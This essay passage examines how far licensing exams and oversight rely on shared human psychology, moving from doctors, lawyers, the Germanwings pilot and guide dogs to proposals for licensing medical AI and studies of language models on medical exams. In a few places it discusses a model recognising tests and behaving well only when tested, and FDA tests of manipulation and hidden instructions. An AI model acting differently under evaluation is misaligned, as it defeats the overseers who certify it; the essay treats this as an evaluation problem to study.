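The line Abulela and colleagues found between licensing exam scores and patient deaths comes only from doctors who knew enough to pass. Extending it to a doctor three standard deviations below average gives a patient death rate of about 3.2%, compared with 2.7% for an average doctor. That is hard to believe of someone who knows almost no medicine, and the risk may climb steeply below the passing score. But medical schools presumably stop most such people before they sit the exam, so the exam is not solely responsible for keeping them out.

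The Canadian study is unusual in including some people who failed. The clinical skills exam was new, and the provinces licensed 52 doctors who never passed it. This is too few to support firm conclusions, since at the average complaint rate they would have had only about ten upheld complaints in total. On the written section about clinical decisions, complaints rose as scores fell from 600 to 450, but Tamblyn and colleagues found no systematic rise below that. This is weak evidence against a steep rise in complaints at low scores, at least among people who had finished medical school.

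### Typical and maximum performance

A candidate taking an exam knows that someone is judging her, tries as hard as she can, and only has to keep it up for a few hours. Psychologists call this maximum performance, and they call what she does on an ordinary day typical performance. In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli studied the difference among supermarket cashiers. They asked the cashiers to ring up a standard set of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could, and compared their speeds with those that the stores' electronic registers recorded during normal shifts. The two speeds correlated only weakly, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest at work.

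When later researchers pooled studies of typical and maximum performance, they found a correlation of about 0.4 between the two. Even an exam that measured doctors' best work perfectly would therefore correlate with their ordinary work at only about 0.4.

The usual explanation is effort. *Working Hard and Working Smart*, by Klehe and Anderson, reports an experiment in which 138 people searched the internet and tried harder under maximum-performance conditions. When everyone is trying hard, the remaining differences mostly reflect ability. An exam therefore provides almost no information about who will keep trying on an ordinary day and who won't. The student files that Papadakis and colleagues read did contain such information, because they described how students behaved over several years, and this may be why they predicted disciplinary action better than any score.

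Examination boards can tolerate this gap because people who aren't trying, like people who are tired, get worse in familiar ways. A cashier who isn't trying still rings up groceries, only more slowly. The definition of the two kinds of performance doesn't require this. A candidate could in principle do something quite different once the test was over, as some researchers fear a language model might if it could recognize tests.

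### Lawyers who never took the bar exam

If exams predict later conduct so loosely, licensed people might be safe practitioners mainly because of years of training, supervision by colleagues and the threat of losing the license, and the exam might add little. The direct way to find out would be to license some people without an exam and see how they behave. No board will pick those people at random, but some American states have done something close to this with lawyers.

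Some U.S. states had a "diploma privilege", which let some law graduates practice without taking the bar exam. Four of these states abolished it in the 1980s and began requiring everyone to take the exam. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, Rozema (2021) used this change to estimate how the exam affected the share of lawyers whom state authorities publicly sanctioned. Lawyers licensed before and after the change were sanctioned at similar rates during their first ten years of practice. Small differences appeared after a decade, and larger but still modest ones after two decades.

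*Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* reports that Wisconsin, which kept its diploma privilege, disciplines lawyers who used it at the same rate as its other lawyers, and that the state's complaint rate is similar to that of other places. The article acknowledges a few studies in which lawyers who had struggled with the bar exam were more likely to commit misconduct. Both findings can be true because people who fail can usually retake the exam, so many of those whose scores indicate a higher risk end up practicing anyway.

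The bar exam may still be useful, because it mainly tests legal knowledge, and a lawyer who gives poor advice out of ignorance will probably never be publicly sanctioned for it. The same is true in medicine, where 74% of the 740 violations in the Papadakis study were for unprofessional behavior and only 6% for incompetence or health problems. Rozema therefore measured the exam against something it was not designed to prevent. The lawyers licensed without an exam had also finished law school, so the study compared training plus an exam with training alone. Still, if the exam were an important check on lawyers' honesty, a difference in sanctions should have appeared in the first ten years.

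Other studies contain more direct signs that institutions matter. Abulela and colleagues found that, before any adjustment, differences between hospitals accounted for 12% of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between doctors for 5%. The hospital share stayed about the same after they adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and other recorded characteristics. In the Canadian study, doctors in Quebec had less than half as many upheld complaints per year of practice as doctors in Ontario, though they had all taken the same exam. This gap is wider than the one between the best and worst communicators, but some of it may come from how the two provinces handle complaints.

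*Do Canadian Medical Licensing Exam Scores Correlate with Physicians’ Future Performance* (2024) followed 539 family doctors in Alberta. Those with lower exam scores had more complaints that the regulator did not dismiss, and those with hospital privileges had fewer, perhaps because hospitals run their own quality checks. Only 38 doctors had such a complaint, so neither result is very secure.

### Dividing the credit

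None of these studies measures what share of the low failure rate comes from exams. Exams clearly reduce failures of skill to some extent. Among doctors who passed, patient deaths fall by a few percent for each standard deviation increase in score, and the benefit of excluding those who failed is unknown but could be larger. The bar exam results suggest that an exam does little more to prevent misconduct among people who have already been through professional training.

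Institutions probably deserve more of the credit, but the evidence comes from comparing hospitals or provinces that differed fairly little from one another. Researchers did not compare hospitals with places where doctors had no training, colleagues or regulator.

Every doctor, lawyer and cashier in these studies was human, so the psychology they shared did not vary. Researchers calculate correlations from differences between people, so a cause that is the same for everyone cannot show up in them, however important it is. The low correlations are therefore not evidence that the shared-psychology premise is unimportant. They may even suggest that it is important, since weak screening does little damage when few candidates would do harm anyway.

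The institutional explanation also depends on shared psychology. Of the 696 complaints that Canadian regulators upheld, only 71 led to counseling, further training or discipline, and the rest ended in spoken or written warnings. None led to immediate loss of a license. A warning works on a doctor who is ashamed of it, or who worries about her income or what her colleagues will think. Papadakis and colleagues found that students whose files repeatedly described them as unable to take criticism or improve had about three times the odds of later discipline, as one would expect if the system relies on people responding to correction.

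Training and supervision rest on similar assumptions. A supervisor who corrects a trainee once assumes that she will remember the correction next month and apply it to similar patients, rather than only avoid the mistake while he is in the room. Only the harshest sanction, taking away a license, works without such assumptions, because it stops any practitioner from doing further harm, whatever her motives. But regulators use it only after someone has noticed the harm already done.

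## Cases in which the premise is false or absent

Certification sometimes fails for human candidates and works reasonably well for dogs, and both kinds of case help to show how much it depends on shared human psychology.

### A pilot who kept passing

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately flew the plane into the French Alps while alone in the cockpit, killing all 150 people on board. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of France's air accident investigators, explains how he came to hold a valid medical certificate.

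Airline pilots of his age had to see a specially certified doctor every 12 months. The doctor asked about past psychiatric trouble, then judged the pilot's present state by talking to him and watching his behavior. This worked in 2009, when the airline's medical center learned that he had been severely depressed, withheld his certificate, and restored it only after a psychiatrist judged that he had recovered. The new certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. Every later examiner knew this, but the rules didn't require them to consult a psychiatrist, and none noticed anything worrying.

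Between examinations, the system relied on the pilot to report any decline in his health. His symptoms began in December 2014, about five months after his last examination. He saw several private doctors, and two weeks before the crash one of them referred him for hospital treatment for a possible psychosis. He told neither an aviation doctor nor his employer. Neither did the private doctors, in a country where breaking medical confidentiality is punishable by up to a year in prison. In his last three months he had six documented periods of sickness and flew on 35 days. No pilot who flew with him reported a concern.

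Self-reporting assumes that an ill pilot will notice he is ill and care enough about his passengers to say so. BEA points out that a psychotic illness damages the judgment he would need to do this. The co-pilot also had ordinary reasons to keep quiet. He loved flying, and if he lost his license, his insurance would make a single payment of about €60,000, roughly what his training had cost, and would not cover his lost income.

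BEA lists earlier cases going back to 1982, when a captain with schizophrenia crashed a Japanese airliner into the sea. In 1996, a British first officer became frightened of the altitude in mid-flight and later admitted to taking psychotropic medication that he hadn't declared. Colleagues sometimes recognized the trouble in time. On a JetBlue flight in 2012, the captain began to talk incoherently about religion and said that "things just don't matter". Once the captain had left the cockpit, the first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help him land. He didn't need psychiatric training to do this, because people can often tell when someone has stopped making sense, though they are much worse at it when the person hides it.

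### What regulators could do next

Because the failure was a familiar human one, regulators knew roughly what to change. Three days after the crash, the European aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1042* (2018) then required airlines to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts line flying, and to offer a support program that doesn't punish pilots for using it. It also introduced random alcohol testing. BEA also wanted airlines to reduce the financial harm of losing a license, and noted that French nuclear workers who are found unfit move to another job on the same salary. These measures mostly try to make people less afraid to be honest, which makes sense only if fear is what keeps them quiet.

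It is less clear whether the rules work. Franklin (2024), summarizing EASA's first review of them in *Peer Support Evaluation*, says that it is too early to draw conclusions about effectiveness and that only about 14% of airplane operators responded. The new assessment may not address the problem, since Aviation Week's *Europe’s Flight Crew Mental Health Rules Take Effect* explains that it was meant to establish whether pilot and company suit each other, not to assess mental health. A speaker quoted in the British Safety Council's *Clearer skies ahead* estimates that 3% to 4% of pilots approach a support program, while about 20% of people have some mental health issue at some point. The comparison exaggerates the gap if the first figure covers a few years and the second a lifetime, but it probably means that many pilots still keep quiet.

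Better interviews would not obviously help. Most specialists BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots, because sudden psychosis is rare, nobody can predict its onset, and a pilot can fake good health. Aviation medicine usually tolerates about a 1% risk of a pilot becoming incapacitated, since a second pilot can take over. For mental disorders that might lead to a deliberate crash, BEA suggests a target of 0.01%, but admits nobody has shown that more thorough assessments would meet it.

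So an examiner can share a candidate's psychology, know how minds like his go wrong, and still pass him. After the crash, the same knowledge let investigators explain the pilot's silence and propose ways to make the next pilot less likely to stay silent. That is valuable, but it doesn't enable an examiner to identify the next such pilot in an interview.

### Candidates without the usual conscience

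Unlike the co-pilot, who hid an illness, some people hide that they lack the motives examiners take for granted. Psychopathy, for example, is a personality pattern that includes callousness, manipulation and little remorse. An examiner who imagines how guilty she herself would feel after harming a patient will predict a psychopathic doctor's behavior poorly.

People high in psychopathy can do well in front of assessors. One example is conditional release from prison, which is a kind of certification. In a 2009 study of 310 men in Canadian prisons, Stephen Porter, Leanne ten Brinke and Kevin Wilson found that those who scored high on psychopathy were about two and a half times as likely as the others to obtain conditional release, although they had worse criminal histories and reoffended more.

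Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Employers use integrity tests to screen applicants for dishonesty, and some of these tests ask openly about theft. George Alliger and Stephen Dwight (2000) reviewed experiments and found that people told to fake their answers could raise their scores considerably, especially on tests that ask openly. Integrity tests still have some value, partly because many dishonest applicants think everyone steals and see no reason to deny it. But the tests work best on people who don't realize which answers look honest.

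This is why assessors who use the standard psychopathy checklist, devised by the psychologist Robert Hare, read a person's files as well as interviewing him. Hare's instructions allow them to rate someone from good files alone, but not from an interview alone. It is much easier to be charming for two hours than to have been charming to every teacher, employer and former partner for twenty years. The student files in the Papadakis study had the same advantage.

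The checklist depends on psychopathic people resembling one another. They lack some motives that most people have, but psychologists have studied them for decades and can describe how they tend to behave. The premise in its simple form is therefore false for these candidates, and examiners rely instead on knowledge of psychopathic people as a group.

### How much people share across cultures

Examiners may overestimate how much even ordinary people have in common. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argue that behavioral scientists make claims about all humans from studies of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Reviewing research on fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and several other subjects, they found substantial variation between populations, with people from those societies often at the extremes.

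Henrich and colleagues' most famous example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with fins that open outward at its ends looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back over it. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and his colleagues showed versions of it to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. American students saw a strong illusion, while San foragers in southern Africa seemed hardly to see it. Segall proposed that people who grow up among right-angled rooms learn to read such fins as nearer or farther corners. Henrich and colleagues took this to suggest that if culture can change something as basic as seeing, researchers cannot assume that any other mental process is unaffected by culture.

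Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue, partly from experiments on animals, that this account is almost certainly false. Researchers rewarded guppies for swimming to the longer of two lines, then showed them the two equal lines with fins. The guppies swam to the one that looks longer to people. Pigeons, horses, capuchin monkeys and lizards also appear to see the illusion. Flies show signs of it too, and it is hard to see how they would have learned it from carpentry, as a horse raised in a barn might have.

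Amir and Firestone also point out that the illusion survives without straight lines, that it occurs in senses other than vision, and that people born blind experience it after surgery gives them sight. The older field studies disagree with one another. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two peoples from the jungles of India saw the illusion more strongly than the English, the opposite of what the carpentry theory predicts.

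This is a convincing case against the claim that culture creates the illusion, but a weaker one against the milder claim that culture changes its strength. The fact that guppies see the illusion does little to explain why some groups of people see it more strongly than others. The argument about vision also remains unsettled because tests of other illusions have since found large differences between people in rural Namibia and British and American participants.

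Evidence about vision is probably of little use to an examiner, though. She relies on candidates feeling shame when corrected, or being willing to question a senior colleague, and the Müller-Lyer dispute does not settle how much these vary. If she expects every junior doctor to contradict a surgeon who is about to make a mistake, she may be wrong about trainees who grew up learning to defer to their elders. There is some direct evidence that exam results remain informative across backgrounds, since scores on the American exam were related to patient deaths even among the foreign-trained doctors in Norcini's first study. But those doctors had all passed the exam and gone on to work in American hospitals, which presumably made them more alike than doctors worldwide.

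One matching error is weak evidence of a shared psychology. Guppies make one of the best-known human errors, but nobody would conclude that they share human motives or will fail as people do in other situations. An examiner would need many matching errors, preferably in the kind of task she is certifying.

### Certified dogs

Certification can work without shared human psychology. Organizations certify guide dogs to lead blind people across busy roads and detection dogs to search luggage for explosives. Both jobs involve risk to human life, and the dogs are certified after tests and training. A dog doesn't know what a license is, fear losing its income, or feel professional shame after a mistake.

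Early tests predict which dogs will succeed, though far from perfectly. Deborah Duffy and James Serpell (2012) analyzed questionnaires that volunteer puppy raisers filled in for thousands of young guide and service dogs. Dogs that later completed their training had scored better, on average, on most traits at both six and twelve months. The raisers had lived with the dogs, so their answers were closer to a long record of ordinary behavior than to an exam. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks because the study measured success by the schools' own decisions to keep dogs, rather than by how safely the dogs later guided people.

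A sympathetic human would not guess some of the things that predict success. Emily Bray and colleagues (2017) followed 98 puppies at a guide-dog school in New Jersey and found that those with the most attentive mothers were more likely to fail, possibly because they had less practice at dealing with small difficulties. The school could use the finding without knowing the reason, because it had records of the mothers and knew how the puppies turned out.

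Detection dogs fail in their own ways. In 2011, Lisa Lit and colleagues asked 18 handlers to search rooms with their dogs, and told them that pieces of red paper marked some of the places where a scent was hidden. No scent was hidden anywhere, but the handlers reported alerts in most of the searches, especially at the marked places. Either the dogs were responding to their handlers' expectations, or the handlers were seeing alerts that hadn't happened. A test in which the handler knows the answer can't rule out either, so a good examiner hides the answer from both handler and dog. People had to learn this about dogs and handlers, just as teachers had to learn how children misread "prime".

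Shelter dogs are a useful comparison because they all belong to one species. Many shelters test dogs for aggression before offering them for adoption, for instance by pulling at their food with a plastic hand. *No better than flipping a coin*, a 2016 paper by Gary Patronek and Janis Bradley, argues that a failed test is very weak evidence of how a dog will behave in a home. This is partly because shelters are noisy and frightening, and staff may know nothing about the dog's past. It is also because few shelter dogs are dangerously aggressive, so even a fairly accurate test would fail many safe dogs.

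Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 shelter dogs would bite someone seriously in a home. A test catches 70 of them but also fails a fifth of the 900 safe dogs, or 180, so 72% of the dogs that fail are safe. An equally accurate test of 1,000 guide-dog candidates, half of them unsuitable, would fail 350 unsuitable dogs and 100 suitable ones, so only 22% of the dogs that fail would be suitable. Some of the difference between a good and a bad record therefore comes from how common the problem is among the dogs tested, rather than from the test or the dogs' minds.

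The schools also have advantages that a shelter could not easily copy. They breed from dogs whose relatives have done well, so each puppy resembles many earlier dogs they have records of. They watch it for well over a year and test it again if something looks wrong. The job is narrow, and a person holds the harness throughout. A dog that starts to chase pigeons can be retrained or retired. This falls short of the certification that lets a doctor see patients alone.

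A dog also isn't trying to get certified. It may behave better when a trainer is near, but it doesn't work out what the trainer is looking for and fake that behavior until it is certified. Working dogs therefore show that certification can succeed without human motives, but not that it can succeed when the candidate has unfamiliar motives and understands the exam.

### Knowing the population

The example of dogs suggests a weaker premise. It may be enough for a candidate to come from a well-studied population whose members keep failing in the same ways, even if the candidate doesn't have a human mind. For dogs, someone has to keep records of those failures. Examiners of people need little extra study, because teachers, courts and hospitals have recorded human failures for centuries and everybody has grown up among people.

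This version fits the difficult human cases better than the original premise does. Psychopathic people lack some common motives but have a recognizable pattern of their own. Trainees from another culture may differ from the examiner in ways she can discover. Investigators in 2015 could learn from a crash in 1982 because pilots still had the same basic psychology.

The weaker premise might also help examiners certify AI by its behavior. Developers release models in successive versions, often trained by similar methods on overlapping text, and each version may handle more conversations in a week than a doctor has in a lifetime. If version six fails in much the same ways as versions one to five, an examiner could use the earlier versions' records to assess it, as a guide-dog school uses the records of earlier litters to assess a new one.

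She could check whether they do by writing down, before testing each new version, which tasks she expects it to fail, using only its predecessors' records. If her predictions were much more accurate than guesses based on each task's apparent difficulty, for several versions in a row, she would have evidence of a stable population. This wouldn't require any view about whether the models think like people.

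Developers can change the data, the method and the size of the network all at once, while a dog breeder can only work with the dogs she has. A light revision of an existing model may be something like another puppy from the same parents. One trained from scratch in a new way may be more like a new breed, or a new kind of animal, and the examiner can't tell which from the version number.

The number of versions is also small. For faults that belong to a whole model, such as a willingness to deceive its users in some rare situation, a million conversations with one version count as one case, because all its copies are alike. If ten versions, treated as independent draws from one population, have shown no such fault, the examiner can be 95% confident only that the chance of the fault in the eleventh is below about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A guide-dog school with records of several hundred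 dogs can be far more precise. Closely related versions are not independent, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent draws would.

Developers also repair the failures they find, which is good for users but makes the record of old versions partly a list of problems that the new one doesn't have. Breeders select against known faults too, but slowly enough that old records stay useful. Human psychology doesn't change after a year of bad exam results, so the records of past candidates stay useful as well.

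The greatest difficulty is that models, unlike guide dogs, become more capable from one version to the next. A puppy too small to reach the kitchen counter never steals food from it, but that doesn't show how it will behave once it can reach. Similarly, a model that can't distinguish a test from real work can't behave well only in tests, so its clean record provides no reassurance about a successor that can tell them apart. The examiner could use past versions to predict the failures those versions were able to commit. For other failures, she would need a different kind of evidence before the first one occurred.

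## Licensing exams given to language models

Regulators have to decide soon what a medical AI system must do before it treats patients, and they can't wait for ten versions of a model to build up a record. Several American doctors and lawyers suggest regulating such a system like a new doctor. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, start from a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. But people can ask a language model about almost anything, so Bressman and colleagues think a license would suit it better than a device clearance, though they admit letting AI practice independently "may still be a stretch".

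### What the proposals ask for

Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, summarizes how the Bressman scheme would work. An AI system would first pass "national board examinations" in a fixed list of competencies, then spend a supervised "residency" in accredited health centers. Its license would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients, and how independently. Each hospital could narrow those privileges or switch the system off. Developers would run updated tests every year, and a board could put a system on probation, demand a patch or revoke the license.

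In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific licensing proposal in JAMA. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. A model would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. The license would last a year or two and cover a defined job, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing alone.

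The FDA took up the idea on August 18, 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and explicitly proposes no policy. Rules may be a long way off, since key guidance came years after a similar paper in 2019, according to a law firm's alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is considering what it calls a competency-based approach. It used to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it concedes, in a passage quoted by Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, that the range of possible inputs and outputs may now be too large for this to be practical.

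The FDA offers the medical profession as a precedent. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the agency's observation that "clinicians are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". This is true, but it shows only that society accepts partial tests for candidates whose minds examiners already know well. The fact that a device cannot be tested in every scenario is no reason to think that testing it in a few is enough.

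The FDA seems partly aware of this, because its proposed exam differs a lot from a human one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, lists ten things to test. A medical student would recognize some of them, such as knowledge of current guidelines and calculating doses from weight and kidney function. The unfamiliar tests include running the same case repeatedly, paraphrasing it, changing the order of the facts and prolonging the conversation. Testers would also try to get the device to act outside its intended role through emotional manipulation or hidden instructions, and check whether it detects an error returned by a software tool. Medical boards don't check whether a human candidate's diagnosis changes when a case is paraphrased. Even with these additions, the agency can only test for failures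 that somebody has already noticed in language models.

### Which requirements borrow the premise

The exam depends most heavily on shared human psychology. When a human candidate gets a median score, a board can infer that the candidate is an ordinary doctor, and it knows from long experience what ordinary doctors are like. The same score from a model shows only that the model is ordinary at answering the questions. The FDA's possible standard for open-ended answers has a similar weakness. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency's suggestion to compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Suppose each doctor misses 2% of strokes, in no particular pattern. A device with the same miss rate might miss nearly every stroke in patients who describe their symptoms in one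 unusual way. A second doctor would often catch a stroke that the first one missed, but a second copy of the device would miss it again.

The residency relies less on the assumption of shared human psychology than the exam does, because reviewers watch the system do the real job and can measure its common errors in that clinic by counting them. But even 3,000 cases without a serious error would be consistent with a rate of about 0.1%, or 300 serious errors in the next 300,000 patients. Human residents also see a limited number of patients, so their supervisors must judge what sort of doctor each has become. Anyone who ends a model's residency after a few thousand good cases is making the same kind of judgment, but without the shared psychology that supports it for human residents.

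Bergman also makes a less obvious assumption, that the licensed system will pass a case to a human when it looks serious or falls outside the license. Doctors do this partly because they can sense when a case is beyond their ability, or fear what will happen if they continue. A model has to get this ability from training or from added rules. The FDA's list does at least include tests of it, in which sending everyone to the emergency room counts as a failure.

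The other requirements would make sense for any kind of candidate. With a narrow scope, the examiner has to extrapolate less. With monitoring, clinicians can check the work itself instead of inferring its quality from an exam. If a system handles a million cases and clinicians read one in fifty, a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 cases will happen about 100 times, and the clinicians will see about two instances, whether or not a human would ever have made that mistake. They still have to recognize it as a mistake, and by then most of the other 98 patients will already have received the wrong advice.

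An expiry date addresses the risk that a developer will replace the model behind a medical product overnight, which hardly arises with doctors. The FDA asks how manufacturers would detect such a change when another company supplies the model. A license would need to cover one particular version and lapse when it changes. Revocation would be harder to use than it is with doctors. Suspending a doctor removes only that doctor, whereas a single model might run 500 rural clinics, many of which have nobody else, on Bergman's own description. A regulator may well hesitate to suspend it.

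The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, which would save its clients money, and reasonably points out that a study done before launch covers only one version and one group of patients. The trade would shift the evidence away from the exam, which is where certification depends most on the premise of shared psychology. It also means that failures would be discovered when patients encounter them. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has offered this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

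### Utah's prescription pilot

Since December 2025, Utah has let a start-up called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the system, which looks at the patient's prescription history, asks some clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. It covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the system can renew drugs in that class on its own. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived those requirements and the FDA signaled that it would not intervene.

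This is certification in nearly the full sense, with almost no exam, a short supervised period and a narrow scope. The narrow scope is the best part of the design, because a physician has already chosen the drug and the state has excluded the drugs that people most often misuse.

The supervised period is weaker evidence of safety. If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate in that class is below about 1.2%. A reviewer who has approved 200 sensible renewals in a row may also read the next 50 less carefully. Doctronic told the state that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but the company reviewed those cases itself, and urgent care is different from renewing prescriptions. One of its founders called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a claim that a sample of 500 cases cannot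 support.

On April 20, 2026, most members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports their objections. Nobody had consulted them, and they worried about some of the drugs on the list. The company was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients, which several members considered practicing medicine without a license. They also asked who would be liable for a mistake, and learned that individual physicians could not opt their patients out. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths".

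The state refused to halt the pilot, on the grounds that it was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviews every decision before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second phase, physicians would review decisions only afterward. The state's answer to the fear of immediate harm is reasonable, but it also means that the pilot had not yet produced evidence about the system working unsupervised, which is what the state eventually wants it to do. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board still wanted the pilot halted.

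Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raises a more specific worry. He told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come in for a renewal sometimes mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it. Any competent doctor would follow up on such a remark, so exams don't need to test for it. Somebody should test whether an AI system does, and this would be easy to do by having test patients mention a rash while answering a question about something else.

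### Scores near the ceiling

In early 2023, Tiffany Kung and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored near the passing mark of about 60% on practice questions for the written US medical licensing exam. By August 2025, Shansong Wang and colleagues at Emory University had reported an average of about 95% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on official sample questions, and the company OpenEvidence had claimed that its medical system answered every question correctly. These results are for published questions rather than the secure exam, but models that score this well would almost certainly score above Bergman's median.

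The link between doctors' exam scores and patient deaths can't be assumed to hold for a language model, even one that scores higher than any of those doctors. The doctors had all examined patients for years before they practiced alone, so the exam didn't need to test that skill. In 2021 the American exam dropped its session with actors playing patients, partly because nearly everyone from American schools passed it.

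### Altering the questions

A simple way to test what a high score means is to change the questions slightly. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025, JAMA Network Open) took questions from a well-known medical exam set and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Someone who had reasoned her way to the original answer should notice that it is missing. All six models scored lower on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, dropped about 9 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 dropped about 38.

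Memorization may explain part of the drop in models' scores when the correct answer is changed to "none of the above". But people also find such questions harder, because they have to rule out every option instead of recognizing the right one. Without doctors' scores on the same altered questions, we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to models.

For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), Maxime Griot and colleagues tested both physicians and language models on an invented gland called the Glianorex. They had GPT-4 write a textbook about it and produced multiple-choice questions from the book. No model could have memorized the answers, since the organ doesn't exist. Physicians who had not seen the book scored 27%, about what they would get by guessing among four options. Language models that had not seen it scored about two thirds. The models must have been using cues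 in the wording, such as which option sounded most like a textbook. They may have had an unfair advantage because another language model wrote the material, but the result shows that a model can do well on a medical exam without the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

A third kind of alteration is closer to the nurse's shorthand. Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) added typos, extra spaces, uncertain phrases or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The models they tested became about 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage the problem at home. A busy doctor might also take a rambling message less seriously, so the effect of dramatic language is ambiguous, but extra spaces seem less likely to change a doctor's advice.

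### Patients instead of questions

An exam question contains all the relevant facts. Shreya Johri and colleagues (2025), in Nature Medicine, turned 2,000 written cases into conversations in which the model had to get the facts from a simulated patient. GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis from four options in 82% of the written cases but only 63% of the conversations. Both formats required the same medical knowledge, so the model seems to have lost most of those 19 points by asking the wrong questions or failing to put the answers together.

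*First, Do NOHARM* (2025), by David Wu and colleagues, estimated how well exam-style scores predict models' behavior on realistic work. The study gave 31 models 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice, and had specialists judge which recommendations would be harmful. The models' safety correlated with their scores on existing tests at about 0.6, higher than the 0.4 that the best hiring methods achieve with people, so exam scores do have some predictive value for models. But the sample ranged from weak models to very strong ones, so the correlation is of little use for comparing two models that both score 95%. The worst models gave advice that risked severe harm in about 22% of cases, and about three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. The best models were safer than the generalist doctors who took part.

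The best-known result on transfer is a randomized trial at the University of Oxford, which Andrew Bean and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

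| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | about 95% | about 56% |
| People using a model | below 35% | below 45% |

People with a model did no better than those without one. The trial doesn't show that medical AI lacks a real understanding of medicine, though journalists have cited the gap between the rows as proof. Bean and colleagues read the conversations and found that the models had mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of them. So the score fell about 25 points between the full description and the conversation, often because people left out important details. It fell roughly 35 more points after the model had named the condition, because people overlooked it or preferred another suggestion. A model's way of thinking cannot explain why a person ignored a correct answer,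 though a clearer explanation from the model might have helped.

In a more troubling pair of conversations, two people sent nearly the same description of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. A doctor who gave such inconsistent advice would alarm her colleagues. This is only one pair, but it concerns the model's own behavior rather than what people did with its answers.

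A study in Kenya provides further evidence that the interaction matters. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, gave some clinicians an assistant based on GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI helped run the study, and the assistant was carefully designed to interrupt only when it detected a problem. Still, the same model helped trained staff but not members of the public, so its exam scores could not have predicted either result.

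### Three explanations for a gap

A model may do worse at work than on an exam because it doesn't think like us, because it memorized the questions, or because the exam is a bad measure of the work. People often conclude that the first explanation is right, but researchers could distinguish among the three by giving the right tests to both models and doctors.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
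|---|---|---|
| Memorized questions | New questions of the same kind and difficulty | The model's score falls and the doctors' scores don't |
| A poor exam | The realistic task | Doctors with good exam scores struggle with it too |
| Non-human cognition | Known material with details changed that no competent doctor would care about | The model's answers change and the doctors' don't |

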